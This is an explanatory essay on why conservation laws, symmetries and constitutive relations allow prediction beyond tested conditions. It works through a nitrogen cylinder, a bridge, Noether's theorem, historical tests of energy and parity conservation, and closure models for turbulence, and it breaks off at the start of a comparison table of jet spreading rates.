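# How conservation laws, symmetries and material relations support prediction in untested conditions, and whether neural networks have an equivalent

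## What it takes to predict a condition nobody has tested

Scientists and engineers often have to predict what will happen in conditions they cannot test. Climate scientists predict how the atmosphere will behave when it is warmer than any instrument has recorded. Weapons laboratories certify nuclear weapons without test explosions, and geophysicists work out the state of rock far below the deepest borehole. Researchers in all these fields usually combine well-established laws, such as the conservation of energy, with measured rules for how a particular material or process behaves. A cylinder of gas and a bridge show how this combination works, and why it can make predictions further beyond the tested conditions than a curve fitted to old data.

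Interpolation is prediction between measured conditions, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. Someone who knows the density of a gas at 10 bar and 20 bar (1 bar is roughly air pressure at sea level) can interpolate to estimate it at 15 bar. Estimating it at 1,000 bar requires extrapolation, and many different curves pass through the two measurements but diverge at higher pressures. A prediction can also go beyond the data in familiar conditions if it concerns a quantity that nobody measured there.

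### Why a good fit is not enough

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a good match with past data means a model can reproduce the quantities people observed, in the conditions in which they observed them. The match alone does not show whether the model can predict other quantities, or what happens in other conditions.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a match between a model and the data does not prove the model right, because a different model could have led to the same data. Inferring that the model is right from the match is the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. They conclude that agreement with observation can only partly confirm a model, and that the predictive value of models of natural systems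 is always open to question.

Oliver and colleagues aim to establish that a prediction is valid, which is a more modest goal than showing that the model is true. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but engineers still get valid predictions from it because its errors don't significantly affect the things they predict. Oliver and colleagues therefore assess each prediction separately rather than the model's validity in general. In their account, reliable knowledge about the system from sources other than the fit justifies extrapolation. This does not refute Oreskes and colleagues, because the prediction then depends on that outside knowledge, and a good fit may not reveal whether it is wrong.

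Judging predictions individually requires specifying the quantity each one predicts. This quantity of interest is what a decision depends on, and nobody has measured it in the conditions at issue.

### Nitrogen in a cylinder

Suppose an engineer has a cylinder with a piston, holding one litre of nitrogen at 1 bar and 300 kelvin (27 °C). She has tested it up to 100 bar. She needs to know the volume of the gas at 1,000 bar, her quantity of interest, because it determines where the piston stops. She will compress the gas slowly and let heat escape, so that the temperature stays at 300 kelvin.

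Under a conservation law, the total amount of a quantity in a system changes only by what crosses the system's boundary. Two such laws apply here. No nitrogen leaks, so the cylinder still holds its initial 1.12 grams, and density times volume stays constant. Energy crosses the boundary as work and heat, so the internal energy of the gas changes by the work the piston puts in minus the heat that escapes. Both laws hold at any pressure and would hold equally for argon or steam.

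They do not tell her the volume, though. The mass balance is one equation with two unknowns in it, the final density and the final volume. To get any further she needs a constitutive relation, a rule for how a particular material or process responds. The kind she needs is an equation of state, which links a material's pressure, density, temperature and energy. The simplest one for a gas is the ideal-gas law,

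p = ρ R_g T,

where p is the pressure, ρ the density in moles per unit volume, T the temperature and R_g the gas constant, 8.3145 joules per mole per kelvin.

In *A Reference Equation of State for the Thermodynamic Properties of Nitrogen*, Span, Lemmon and colleagues (2000) fitted a much more complex equation to measurements selected from more than 14,000 in the literature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts their tables. At 300 K, the densities in these tables compare with the ideal-gas law's predictions as follows.

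| Pressure (bar) | Reference density (mol per litre) | Ideal-gas density (mol per litre) | Ideal ÷ reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0401 | 0.0401 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 2.011 | 2.005 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 3.988 | 4.009 | 1.005 |
| 200 | 7.587 | 8.018 | 1.057 |
| 500 | 14.70 | 20.05 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 20.38 | 40.09 | 1.97 |
| 10,000 | 38.98 | 400.9 | 10.3 |

The ideal-gas law is accurate to about half a percent across the engineer's tested range, but at 1,000 bar it is wrong by about a factor of two. She expects the litre of gas to shrink to 1.00 cubic centimetre, but it shrinks only to 1.97. This illustrates the logical point above, because her tests could barely distinguish two equations of state that disagree badly at the pressure where she needs an answer.

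Studying the small errors in the tested range more closely would not have helped her. Between 1 and 10 bar, real nitrogen is very slightly denser than the ideal-gas law implies, and the excess grows with pressure. If she had extended that trend in a straight line to 1,000 bar, she would have corrected the ideal-gas density upward by about 16 percent, when the real density is about half the ideal-gas value.

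The sign changes because different processes dominate at different pressures. Nitrogen molecules attract each other weakly at moderate distances and repel each other strongly when they nearly touch. The attraction draws the gas together a little. At 1 bar the molecules are so far apart that neither effect matters much. At 1,000 bar the gas is about 70 percent as dense as liquid nitrogen at its normal boiling point, and repulsion dominates. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same processes dominate, and extrapolation is most dangerous when it crosses from one regime into another.

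Interpolation can go wrong for the same reason. At 1 bar, nitrogen has a density of 29.2 moles per litre at 75 K and 0.16 at 80 K. A straight line between those two measurements gives a density near 12 at 78 K, but nitrogen boils at about 77 K, so at 78 K it is a thin gas.

The internal energy of an ideal gas depends only on temperature, so at a steady 300 K it would not change, and the 17.2 kilojoules per mole of work put in would all leave as heat. The real figures, calculated from Span and colleagues' tables, are 16.3 kilojoules per mole of work in and 19.0 of heat out, so the internal energy falls by 2.7. Conservation of energy holds here, but both sets of figures satisfy it exactly, so the engineer cannot use it to choose between them.

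The same figures show why she has to choose the quantity of interest beforehand. If her decision had concerned the cooling system, the ideal-gas law would have given her a heat load about 9 percent too low, an error that a generous safety margin might absorb. But the law is useless for predicting the volume. *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), treats validation as a check that the quantity of interest lies within some tolerance of the prediction, where the tolerance depends on what the model is for. The report describes a similar case, in which a model captures the large-scale features of a system but misses the small ones. Whether that matters depends on which features are relevant to the decision.

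The cylinder also has symmetries. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the laws, or a function, unchanged. If the engineer carries the cylinder to another room or lays it on its side, the relation between pressure and density stays the same. A gas has no grain, so a small piece of it responds the same way after being turned. These symmetries greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Describing the internal forces at a point in a material generally takes six numbers, because the forces can differ with direction and can shear as well as squeeze. In a gas at rest, symmetry leaves only one, the pressure. Wood is stiffer along the grain than across it, so it has less symmetry, and predicting its behaviour takes more measurements.

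A constitutive relation does not respect symmetries automatically. Fitting a very flexible function to data can easily produce one in which the response of a material with no grain depends on its orientation. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) lists this among the well-documented faults of data-driven constitutive models, along with poor extrapolation beyond the training data and violations of thermodynamics.

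### The composite model

What the engineer has is a composite model: trusted laws with a less trusted constitutive relation inside them. Oliver and colleagues write it in two lines. The trusted part is

R(u, τ; r) = 0,

and the fitted part is

τ ≈ τ_m(u; θ).

Here r describes the problem she has set, namely the amount of gas, its temperature and the force on the piston. She solves for the state u, in this case the density and volume. R stands for the laws, written as an expression that equals zero when everything balances. For the cylinder, these laws are the mass balance and the balance of forces on the piston. They contain τ, the pressure the gas exerts at a given density, but do not determine it, so she uses the relation τ_m to supply it. The symbol θ stands for the numbers people had to get from measurements, such as the gas constant in the ideal-gas law or the many coefficients in Span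 and colleagues' equation. The sign ≈ indicates that τ_m is imperfect even with the best θ.

Most problems need several such relations at once. For a combustion problem, Oliver and colleagues list models of thermodynamics, molecular transport, radiation and chemical reactions, all used within the equations for mass, momentum and energy.

Splitting the model this way helps the engineer locate its errors. If nobody doubts R, any error must be in τ_m. Had she tested up to 200 bar, she would have found that the gas took up about 6 percent more volume than she had calculated. She could have added 6 percent to the calculated volume, but that would not have helped her predict the heat load or the volume at another temperature. If she corrects the equation of state, the correction carries through to everything she calculates from it. The quantities she can observe and the quantity of interest depend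 on the same u and τ, so a test of one can provide evidence about the other. A plain curve of piston position against pressure lacks this connection because it doesn't include R.

### The local range

Composite models seem rather unhelpful in the cylinder example, because the engineer was right to trust her conservation laws and still got the volume wrong by a factor of two. Their usefulness is easier to see in the example of a bridge.

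Suppose a steel bridge has a shape nobody has built before. The problem description r now includes the span, the layout of the members, the traffic and the wind. R is the balance of forces at every point in the structure, which is conservation of momentum for an object at rest. The state u is how far each point moves under load, and the missing quantity τ is the stress, the internal force per unit area. For steel under moderate load, the fitted relation is that stress is proportional to strain, the fractional change in length. The constant of proportionality comes from pulling on steel bars in a laboratory.

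No data exist for this bridge. But each small piece of steel in it responds only to its own strain and temperature, and the shape of the bridge affects it only through those. Suppose the laboratory has stretched bars of this steel by up to 0.1%, and the designer calculates that no part of the loaded bridge will stretch by more than 0.06%. Then the steel stays within the measured conditions, so the designer can interpolate its behavior even though the prediction for the whole bridge is an extrapolation.

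The local range of a constitutive relation covers the conditions at each point in the material, such as strain or temperature, rather than the conditions of the whole system. Oliver and colleagues, who use a building as their example, require that a fitted relation be used only within the local range where it has been calibrated and tested. The system can still be new in many ways, as long as the material stays within that range. Similarly, an engineer can measure a liquid's viscosity in a small rotating device, where the flow varies in only one direction, and then use it to calculate a complicated three-dimensional flow.

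The designer can easily check the local range by solving the equations and looking for any place where the strain or temperature leaves the measured range. The cylinder fails the same check immediately. The pressure on the piston is also the pressure in the gas, so when the engineer extrapolates the system from 100 to 1,000 bar, she extrapolates the equation of state by the same amount. She can tell from the check that her answer is unreliable, but not how far off it might be. She needs measurements of nitrogen at 1,000 bar, which can be made in a small laboratory cell. Such measurements exist, and Span and colleagues give their equation as valid up to 22,000 bar and 1,000 K. With that equation in her model, she is in the designer's position, because the gas is well within the range given for the equation even though nobody has run her cylinder at 1,000 bar.

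The argument for the bridge depends on two assumptions that the check cannot confirm. The first is that only strain and temperature affect the steel's behaviour. If the steel also weakens after millions of passing lorries, then the number of past loadings matters too, and a laboratory that pulled each bar once has not covered the range. The second is that R leaves nothing important out. If the wind can set the deck twisting and the designer has treated wind as a steady sideways push, the bridge may fail even if the calculated strains are small. Noticing this omission takes knowledge of bridges. Oliver and colleagues call such omissions "unknown unknowns" and concede that their procedure for validating composite models may not detect them.

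A trained neural network is a function with many parameters, which its developers have fitted to examples. People who rely on one often want to know what it will do in untested conditions. Which part of a model of its behaviour, if any, could play the role of R?

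## Deciding which laws to trust outside their tested range

The engineer with the nitrogen cylinder was right to rely on mass and energy balances at 1,000 bar, even though she had never checked them there, but she was wrong to rely on the ideal-gas law. Physicists treat the two differently because they have tested some conservation laws very precisely in conditions far from everyday ones, can derive many of them from symmetries, and have a record of experiments in which a law seemed to fail. For some laws, these reasons support different conclusions about how far to trust them.

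### Noether's theorem

In *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918), the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a general link between symmetries and conservation laws. One of her theorem's two conditions is that the system's equations of motion follow from an action. The action is a number calculated for each conceivable history of the system by adding up a function L, the Lagrangian, from the start of the history to its end. For a ball in flight, L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The histories that occur are those for which a tiny change of path makes almost no difference to the action.

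The other condition is a continuous symmetry, a transformation that can be as small as one likes and leaves the action unchanged. Moving an experiment sideways is a continuous transformation because one can move it by any distance. When both conditions hold, each independent continuous symmetry has a corresponding quantity that stays constant. Momentum is constant if shifts in space leave the action unchanged, angular momentum if rotations do, and energy if shifts in time do.

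The energy case takes only a few lines. Let q be the position of an object, v its velocity and L(q, v, t) its Lagrangian. The equation of motion that follows from the action is

d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q.

Define E = v ∂L/∂v − L, and work out how fast it changes:

dE/dt = v [d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂q] − ∂L/∂t.

The equation of motion makes the square bracket zero, so dE/dt = −∂L/∂t. If the laws are the same at all times, L does not depend explicitly on t, so ∂L/∂t is zero and E never changes. For an object of mass m with potential energy V(q), L is ½mv² − V(q) and E is ½mv² + V(q), the total energy.

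The derivation works for any potential V that does not change with time, so the total energy of two nitrogen molecules is conserved even if the force between them at very short range is unknown, as long as it comes from such a potential. The equation of state, however, depends on the detailed shape of V. This is why the engineer could use the energy balance at 1,000 bar but not the ideal-gas law.

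The same lines show when the result fails. Suppose someone stiffens a spring while a weight bounces on it. V now depends on time, and E changes at the rate ∂V/∂t, because the person is doing work that the description leaves out. The condition about the action matters too. A block sliding to a halt obeys m dv/dt = −bv, where b measures the friction. This equation is the same today and tomorrow, but the block's energy falls. No Lagrangian of the form "kinetic minus potential energy" produces it, so the derivation does not apply until the description includes the atoms that the block heats. (Training a neural network resembles the sliding block more than the ball, so Noether-like results for training need their own proofs.)

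Noether's theorem derives energy conservation from the assumptions that an action exists and that the laws stay the same over time, so someone who doubts energy conservation can still doubt either assumption. Noether also proved the converse, from conserved quantity to symmetry. *Are Symmetry Principles Meta Laws* treats this as a puzzle, since physicists usually say that symmetries explain conservation laws and not the other way round. The two-way link is useful for prediction because evidence for the symmetry is also evidence for the conservation law, and vice versa.

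### The precision of the tests

Some of the best tests are of electric charge conservation. The electron is the lightest charged particle, so if it decayed, no lighter particle could carry its charge, and the decay would violate conservation. In *A test of electric charge conservation with Borexino*, Agostini, Appel and colleagues (2015) looked for electrons decaying into a neutrino and a photon. Neutrinos are neutral and pass through almost everything, but the photon would have a fixed energy of 256,000 electronvolts and make a small flash in Borexino, a tank of very pure liquid under an Italian mountain. They found no sign of this decay in 408 days of data and concluded, at 90% confidence, that the electron's lifetime against it is at least 6.6 × 10²⁸ years.

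Each such limit covers one way the law could fail. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* (2022) reports a limit some two thousand times weaker, 3.2 × 10²⁵ years, for an electron that turns into three neutrinos. *Lorentz invariance violation and charge (non--)conservation* points out that the charge on each electron could drift slowly even if electrons never decayed. Measurements of the strength of electric forces over time limit any such drift to 3.6 parts in 10¹⁶ a year, provided that two other constants of nature do not change. These measurements also bear on energy conservation, because if electric forces were strengthening, the Lagrangian would depend on time and energy would not stay constant.

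The evidence about protons shows that tests and derivations can disagree. Physicists count protons and neutrons (and subtract their antiparticles) to get the baryon number, which would change if a proton decayed. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) found no excess of decays into a positron and a neutral pion in years of data from Super-Kamiokande, a huge underground water detector in Japan. It puts the proton's lifetime against that decay above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. A decay into a positron and something invisible is harder to recognize, and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) gives a limit of 1.72 × 10³³ years for it. The Particle Data Group's tables (Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) give a much lower limit, 9 × 10²⁹ years, for the proton's mean life overall. Even at that limit, the engineer's litre of nitrogen, which contains 3.4 × 10²³ protons,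 would lose fewer than one proton in two million years.

Many physicists nevertheless expect protons to decay. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, baryon number is an accidental symmetry, meaning that it follows from the theory's other ingredients and was not put in as a principle. *From Dark Sectors to the Axion-Neutrino Connection* (2025) explains that it holds exactly only if one ignores quantum effects. The separate counts for the electron and its two heavier relatives, each together with its own neutrinos, are also accidental symmetries in the theory. Those counts do change, because neutrinos switch from one type to another in flight. An engineer can safely treat baryon number as fixed, but a cosmologist who wants to explain why the universe contains more matter than antimatter cannot.

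Lorentz symmetry, the principle behind Einstein's relativity, means that the laws take the same form for all observers moving at steady speeds, so light of every energy crosses empty space at the same speed. Some theories of quantum gravity predict tiny departures from this, which would grow with the energy of the light and build up over long distances. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2024) tested for such departures using an exceptionally bright burst of gamma rays. The LHAASO observatory in China detected more than 64,000 photons from the burst, with energies of 0.2 to 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV).

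Cao and colleagues found that if a photon's speed changes in proportion to its energy, the energy scale governing the change is more than ten times the Planck energy, the scale at which many of these theories predict departures. By their formula, a 1 TeV photon would then arrive at most about 0.6 seconds early or late after travelling for two billion years. *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A* (2025) reanalysed the data and got slightly stronger limits. If the change grows with the square of the energy, however, Cao and colleagues' lower limit on the scale is only 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the Planck energy.

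Song and Ma (2025), however, claim in *Lorentz Invariance Violation from Gamma-Ray Bursts* that the symmetry is violated at a scale of about 3 × 10¹⁷ gigaelectronvolts, some 400 times lower than the limit from Cao and colleagues. At that scale the 1 TeV photon would arrive about four minutes late. Song and Ma also conclude that the bursts emit high-energy photons earlier than low-energy ones, which could hide a delay. *Hierarchical Test of Lorentz Invariance with Gamma-Ray Burst Spectral-Lag Measurements* (2025) combined 32 bursts, found no significant evidence of a violation, and identified the modelling of delays at the source as the largest systematic uncertainty. The dispute is therefore largely about how gamma-ray bursts work, and tests of a trusted law usually depend on a less trusted relation in this way.

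### When energy seemed not to balance

In the early 1920s Arthur Compton found that X-rays lose energy when electrons scatter them, as if each X-ray were a particle hitting another particle. Niels Bohr did not believe in particles of light. In 1924 he, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy and momentum balance only on average over many atomic events. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis, 2011) quotes Bothe's later remark that no evidence available at the time contradicted this proposal. All the existing tests involved enormous numbers of atoms, so single events were outside the tested range.

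Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger tested the proposal by checking whether electrons recoil at the same moment that X-rays scatter. If light consists of particles, this happens every time. According to Bohr, Kramers and Slater, electrons recoil only now and then, with no direct connection to the scattered X-rays. Bothe and Geiger put two counters next to each other, one for the recoiling electrons and the other for the scattered X-rays, and recorded both on photographic film. They looked for signals within a thousandth of a second of each other. They estimated that, if the proposal were right, the chance of seeing as many coincidences as they did was 1 in 400,000. They had clear results by April 1925, according to *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*.

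Their experiment showed that the two events occur together, but it did not measure each particle's energy. Compton and Alfred Simon then used a cloud chamber, which makes particle tracks visible, and found that energy and momentum balance when an electron scatters an X-ray. *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023) recounts that most physicists had never wanted to give up the conservation laws and were delighted.

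Beta decay was a harder case because energy really did seem to be missing. In beta decay, a nucleus turns into a different nucleus and emits an electron. Both nuclei have definite energies, so the electron should always carry away the same amount. But in 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons come out with every energy up to a maximum. They may all have started with the maximum and lost some of it on the way out. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by enclosing a source of bismuth-210 in a calorimeter, which measures heat and so would have included any energy the electrons lost. The maximum was about 1.05 million electronvolts, but the calorimeter recorded about 0.35 million per decay, which matched the average energy of the escaping electrons.

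Bohr again considered giving up energy conservation, this time inside the nucleus. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in a letter of December 1930 that the nucleus emits a second, neutral particle, now called the neutrino, which escapes the calorimeter. The neutrino would also balance the angular momentum, which the electron alone could not.

Both ideas accounted for the missing heat, but they implied different things about the electrons' maximum energy. If an electron shares the energy with a neutrino, its energy can approach the total released but never exceed it, whereas if energy balances only on average, there is no obvious reason for a sharp limit. Ellis and Nevill Mott argued in 1933 that the limit equals the energy difference between the initial and final nuclei. Enrico Fermi then used Pauli's particle in a theory that predicted how the electrons' energies are distributed. Clyde Cowan and Frederick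 Reines detected neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) from a nuclear reactor in 1956.

### The symmetry that failed

Mirror symmetry, or parity, means that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. Physicists had good evidence for it in electromagnetism and in the strong force that holds nuclei together, and they assumed it held everywhere. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang were trying to explain some puzzling particle decays. They reviewed the existing experiments on the weak force, which causes beta decay, and found that none had tested parity.

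Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues did so within months. They cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up its nuclear spins with a magnetic field. A nucleus spinning about a vertical axis spins in the same direction when reflected in a horizontal mirror, but an electron that leaves it downward leaves upward in the reflection. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would therefore leave in each direction. Wu's team found in 1957 that more electrons left in the direction opposite to the spin. This excess switched direction with the magnetic field and faded as the sample warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment.

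Parity and the separate counts for the electron and its relatives both failed, and the rest of physics did not depend on either. Theorists could write down a weak force that treats left and right differently, derive it from an action, and still conserve energy, momentum and charge. They could not have let the laws change over time and still derived energy conservation. Parity also differs from energy conservation because reflection is not continuous. One cannot reflect something by a small amount, so Noether's derivation does not apply to parity. This does not explain why parity failed, since the separate counts come from continuous symmetries and failed too.

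The many experiments supporting parity also covered only two forces, and more of the same experiments would not have revealed anything about a third. Some physicists then supposed that the laws stay the same if one reflects a process and also swaps its particles for antiparticles. Experiments on the decay of particles called kaons disproved this in 1964, and Takahashi and colleagues now list measured violations for several families of particles.

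### Where the energy balance itself runs out

The derivation of energy conservation assumes that the laws and the background stay the same over time. In an expanding universe the background changes, because the distances between galaxies grow. Light stretches and loses energy as it crosses this growing space. The oldest light astronomers can see has stretched by a factor of about 1,100, so each photon has about 1/1,100 of its original energy. General relativity has no generally valid definition of total energy that accounts for the lost energy.

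General relativity has no energy conservation law of the ordinary kind. David Hilbert claimed this, and Noether proved it with her second theorem. The theorem applies to symmetries that involve arbitrary functions rather than just a few adjustable numbers, and it yields relations among the equations of motion. General relativity has such symmetries because space and time can be relabelled differently at every point. Energy still balances in any region small enough for the expansion and curvature of space not to matter. At the present rate of expansion, light travelling between distant galaxies loses about 7 parts in 100 billion of its energy each year, while the gas in a steel cylinder does not take part in the expansion.

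A much more common problem is a flow that nobody has listed. If 5% of the nitrogen leaks past the piston seal, an engineer who assumes a fixed mass will predict a volume about 5% too large, even if mass is conserved and the equation of state is perfect. Ellis and Wooster's calorimeter had the same problem because neutrinos carried energy out of it undetected. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* mentions an exotic version, in which charge could leak into extra dimensions and seem to disappear. An imbalance alone does not show whether the law or the list of flows is wrong.

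### Why a law should extend at all

Philosophers disagree about what justifies applying a law in untested conditions. Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, distinguishes constraints from coincidences. Lange (2012) illustrates the difference with gravity and electric forces, both of which conserve energy. This could be a coincidence, if each force conserves energy for a separate reason, or energy conservation could be a constraint that any force would have to satisfy, including forces that do not exist. In an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, Lange likewise claims that an additional force would have obeyed the same symmetries.

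Beta decay comes close to testing Lange's distinction between constraints and coincidences, because it involves the weak force, which was unknown to the physicists who first trusted these laws. Energy conservation held for the weak force, as one would expect of a constraint, but parity conservation failed, so its success with the other forces had been a coincidence. The distinction describes well what Pauli relied on in 1930, but it would not have helped anyone in 1955 identify parity as the coincidence, since physicists then treated both laws as constraints. *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws* (2017) argues that whether a conservation law is a constraint or a coincidence is not simply an empirical matter. If so, a user cannot settle the question by consulting more data.

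On regularity accounts, laws summarize what happens rather than govern it. In David Lewis's version, the laws are the statements that together describe the whole history of the world with the best balance of simplicity and detail. Lange (2008), in *Could the Laws of Nature Change?*, objects that this does not properly explain why laws cannot change. Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, replies to Lange's work on symmetries by arguing that regularity theorists can also give symmetries a special role.

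Regularity accounts handle the historical cases easily, but mostly in retrospect. In the complete history of the world, energy is conserved in beta decay and parity is not, so the best summary of that history includes energy conservation but not parity conservation. In 1930 physicists had only part of that history. Keeping energy conservation made the summary simpler but required an extra particle that nobody had seen. A universal parity law also made the summary simpler, and it seemed to hold until Wu's result. These accounts make it reasonable to prefer simple laws when predicting untested conditions, but they give little help in judging where a simple law will stop working.

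In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), John Norton argues that no single rule governs inferences from examples, and that facts about the particular subject justify each one. A few samples of bismuth are enough to establish the melting point of all bismuth, because chemical elements are generally uniform in such properties, but the same number of wax samples would establish very little about wax in general, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

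Norton's view fits the parity case best. The inference from electromagnetism and the strong force to the weak force needed a fact connecting them, and Lee and Yang noticed before the experiment that nobody had one. Norton's view also makes the Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposal look more reasonable, since a balance over billions of atoms did not by itself justify a claim about each atom. But the facts that justify such inferences are themselves generalizations and need their own evidence. In 1930 Pauli needed nuclei to obey the same energy balance as everything else, which was exactly what Bohr questioned. The sharp limit on electron energies in beta decay later supplied evidence that they do.

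### Checks before holding a law fixed

Anyone about to put a law in the trusted part of a composite model can check most of this in advance.

1. Draw the boundary and list everything that crosses it, then measure as many of the flows as possible directly. A flow worked out as "whatever is left over" makes the balance come out right automatically, so it cannot reveal a leak. The engineer could weigh her cylinder before and after compressing the gas.
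2. Find out whether anyone has tested the law for the same kind of process, not just often. The forces between nitrogen molecules are electrical, and the energies involved are ordinary ones in chemistry, so the cylinder passes easily. The weak force in 1956 did not.
3. If the law comes from a symmetry, check that the conditions hold for the system as described. Friction, an outside drive or a changing background can each break the balance in the description while the full system still obeys it.
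4. Compare the largest violation that the tests still allow with the error that the decision can tolerate. Proton decay may be real, but no cylinder will ever notice it.
5. Decide beforehand what would count as a missing flow if the balance fails. Pauli's particle deserved to be taken seriously because it also explained the angular momentum and the sharp limit. A correction that only restores the total could hide a real failure of the law.

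## Finding what the conservation laws leave undetermined

Once an engineer has decided which laws to hold fixed, she can count unknowns against equations to find how many constitutive relations she still needs. For a moving gas, the balances of mass, momentum and energy supply five equations at every point, because momentum has three components. They contain fourteen unknowns: the density, three components of velocity, the internal energy, six numbers for the internal forces and three for the flow of heat. So nine relations are missing. A stress law supplies six, usually by making the viscous forces proportional to how fast the gas deforms. A heat-flow law supplies the other three by making heat flow down the temperature gradient in proportion to its steepness. These laws introduce two more unknowns, pressure and temperature, so the gas also needs an equation of state that gives both from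 the density and internal energy, for a total of sixteen equations in sixteen unknowns.

Water's density and viscosity barely change in most flows, so the only unknowns are the three velocity components and the pressure. The mass and momentum balances give four equations, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which need no further relation. But when engineers apply these equations to turbulence, they end up with more unknowns than equations.

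### How averaging creates new unknowns

Turbulent flows contain eddies of many sizes, and simulating all of them usually takes too much computation. Engineers often want only the average flow, and solving for that takes about ten orders of magnitude less computation in typical engineering problems, according to *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026).

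The difficulty is that the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. A wind that blows at 9 metres per second half the time and 11 the other half has an average speed of 10, but the square of its speed averages 101 rather than 100. The extra 1 is the mean square of the fluctuations around the average speed.

The momentum balance contains products of this kind. In direction i it is

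∂u_i/∂t + ∂(u_i u_j)/∂x_j = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x_i + ν ∂²u_i/∂x_j²,

where u_i is the velocity in that direction, p the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity divided by the density. A repeated j means a sum over the three directions. The second term is the momentum that the flow carries along with it.

Now write each velocity as a steady mean plus a fluctuation, u_i = U_i + u_i′, and use angle brackets for averages. The fluctuations average to zero, so the mixed terms vanish and

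⟨u_i u_j⟩ = U_i U_j + ⟨u_i′u_j′⟩.

The averaged momentum balance is therefore

∂(U_i U_j)/∂x_j = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂x_i + ∂/∂x_j [ν ∂U_i/∂x_j − ⟨u_i′u_j′⟩],

where P is the mean pressure. It has the same form as before except for the last term. Eddies carry momentum from place to place, and this affects the mean flow as an extra stress would, so engineers call the quantities −ρ⟨u_i′u_j′⟩ Reynolds stresses. Three directions make nine pairs, but the order within a pair doesn't matter, which leaves six different stresses. There are still only four equations, and now there are ten unknowns.

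One could try to derive an equation for the Reynolds stresses. Subtracting the averaged balance from the full one gives an equation for u_i′. Multiplying this by u_j′, adding the same expression with i and j swapped, and averaging gives an exact equation for ⟨u_i′u_j′⟩. But it contains triple products ⟨u_i′u_j′u_k′⟩, of which there are ten, along with unknown averages that involve the pressure and the viscosity. An equation for the triple products brings in fifteen fourfold ones. A much simpler equation, du/dt = −u², shows why this never ends. Averaged over many different starting values, it gives

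d⟨u⟩/dt = −⟨u²⟩,  d⟨u²⟩/dt = −2⟨u³⟩,  d⟨u³⟩/dt = −3⟨u⁴⟩,

and so on, with each average depending on the next one up.

At some level, someone has to stop and add a relation that does not follow from the conservation equations. This relation, called a closure, supplies terms that those equations contain but do not determine. It is needed here because averaging discarded information from the original equations for water, which were complete.

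### Eddy viscosity and the k-epsilon model

The most common closure treats eddies as if they were large molecules. Molecules that wander between fast and slow layers of a gas even out the layers' speeds, which produces viscosity, and eddies do something similar on a larger scale. The closure is

−⟨u_i′u_j′⟩ = ν_t (∂U_i/∂x_j + ∂U_j/∂x_i) − (2/3) k δ_ij.

Here k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass, δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, and ν_t is the eddy viscosity. This reduces the six unknowns to two, k and ν_t. Unlike the viscosity of water, ν_t varies from flow to flow and from point to point, so the model has to supply it too.

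The k-epsilon model calculates it from k and ε, the rate at which the fluctuations lose energy to heat. The units of k are m²/s² and those of ε are m²/s³. The only combination of the two with the units of ν_t, m²/s, is k²/ε, so ν_t = C_μ k²/ε. Away from walls, two more equations track k and ε along the mean flow:

Dk/Dt = G − ε + diffusion,

Dε/Dt = (ε/k)(C₁G − C₂ε) + diffusion,

where G is the rate at which the mean flow feeds energy into the fluctuations. The equation for k is an energy balance in which diffusion stands in for the triple products and pressure terms. Modellers gave the equation for ε a similar form and relied on data for its constants.

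The NASA report *Turbulence Modeling Validation, Testing, and Development* (Bardina, Huang and Coakley, 1997) gives C_μ = 0.09, C₁ = 1.45 (1.44 is more usual) and C₂ = 1.92, plus 1.0 and 1.3 for two constants in the diffusion terms. Simple flows help to set these numbers. For example, turbulence behind a grid in a wind tunnel has almost no mean shear to sustain it, so G is nearly zero. If diffusion is also negligible, k in the equations falls with time as t to the power −1/(C₂ − 1), which is −1.09 for C₂ = 1.92. A modeller can therefore choose C₂ by measuring how fast the turbulence decays.

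### A closure that fits one jet and not another

When a jet of air blows into still air, momentum conservation keeps the momentum crossing each section of the jet per second the same. Far from the nozzle, the only length that can set the jet's width is the distance x from the nozzle, so the width is S times x, where S is a constant called the spreading rate. In a round jet, the momentum flow is proportional to the centreline velocity squared times the width squared, so the velocity falls as 1/x. In a plane jet, which comes from a long slot, the momentum flow is proportional to the velocity squared times the width, so the velocity falls as 1/√x. These results don't require a closure, but predicting the value of S does.

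Bardina and colleagues compared measured spreading rates with those from four eddy-viscosity models. The k-omega model replaces ε with a turbulent frequency ω, the SST model blends k-omega with k-epsilon, and the Spalart–Allmaras model has a single equation for the eddy viscosity. A mixing layer forms between two streams moving at different speeds, and a wake is the slow flow behind an obstacle. The spreading rate is defined differently for some of these flows, so the numbers can be compared across each row but not always down a column.

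| Flow | Measured | k-epsilon | SST | Spalart–Allmaras | k-omega |
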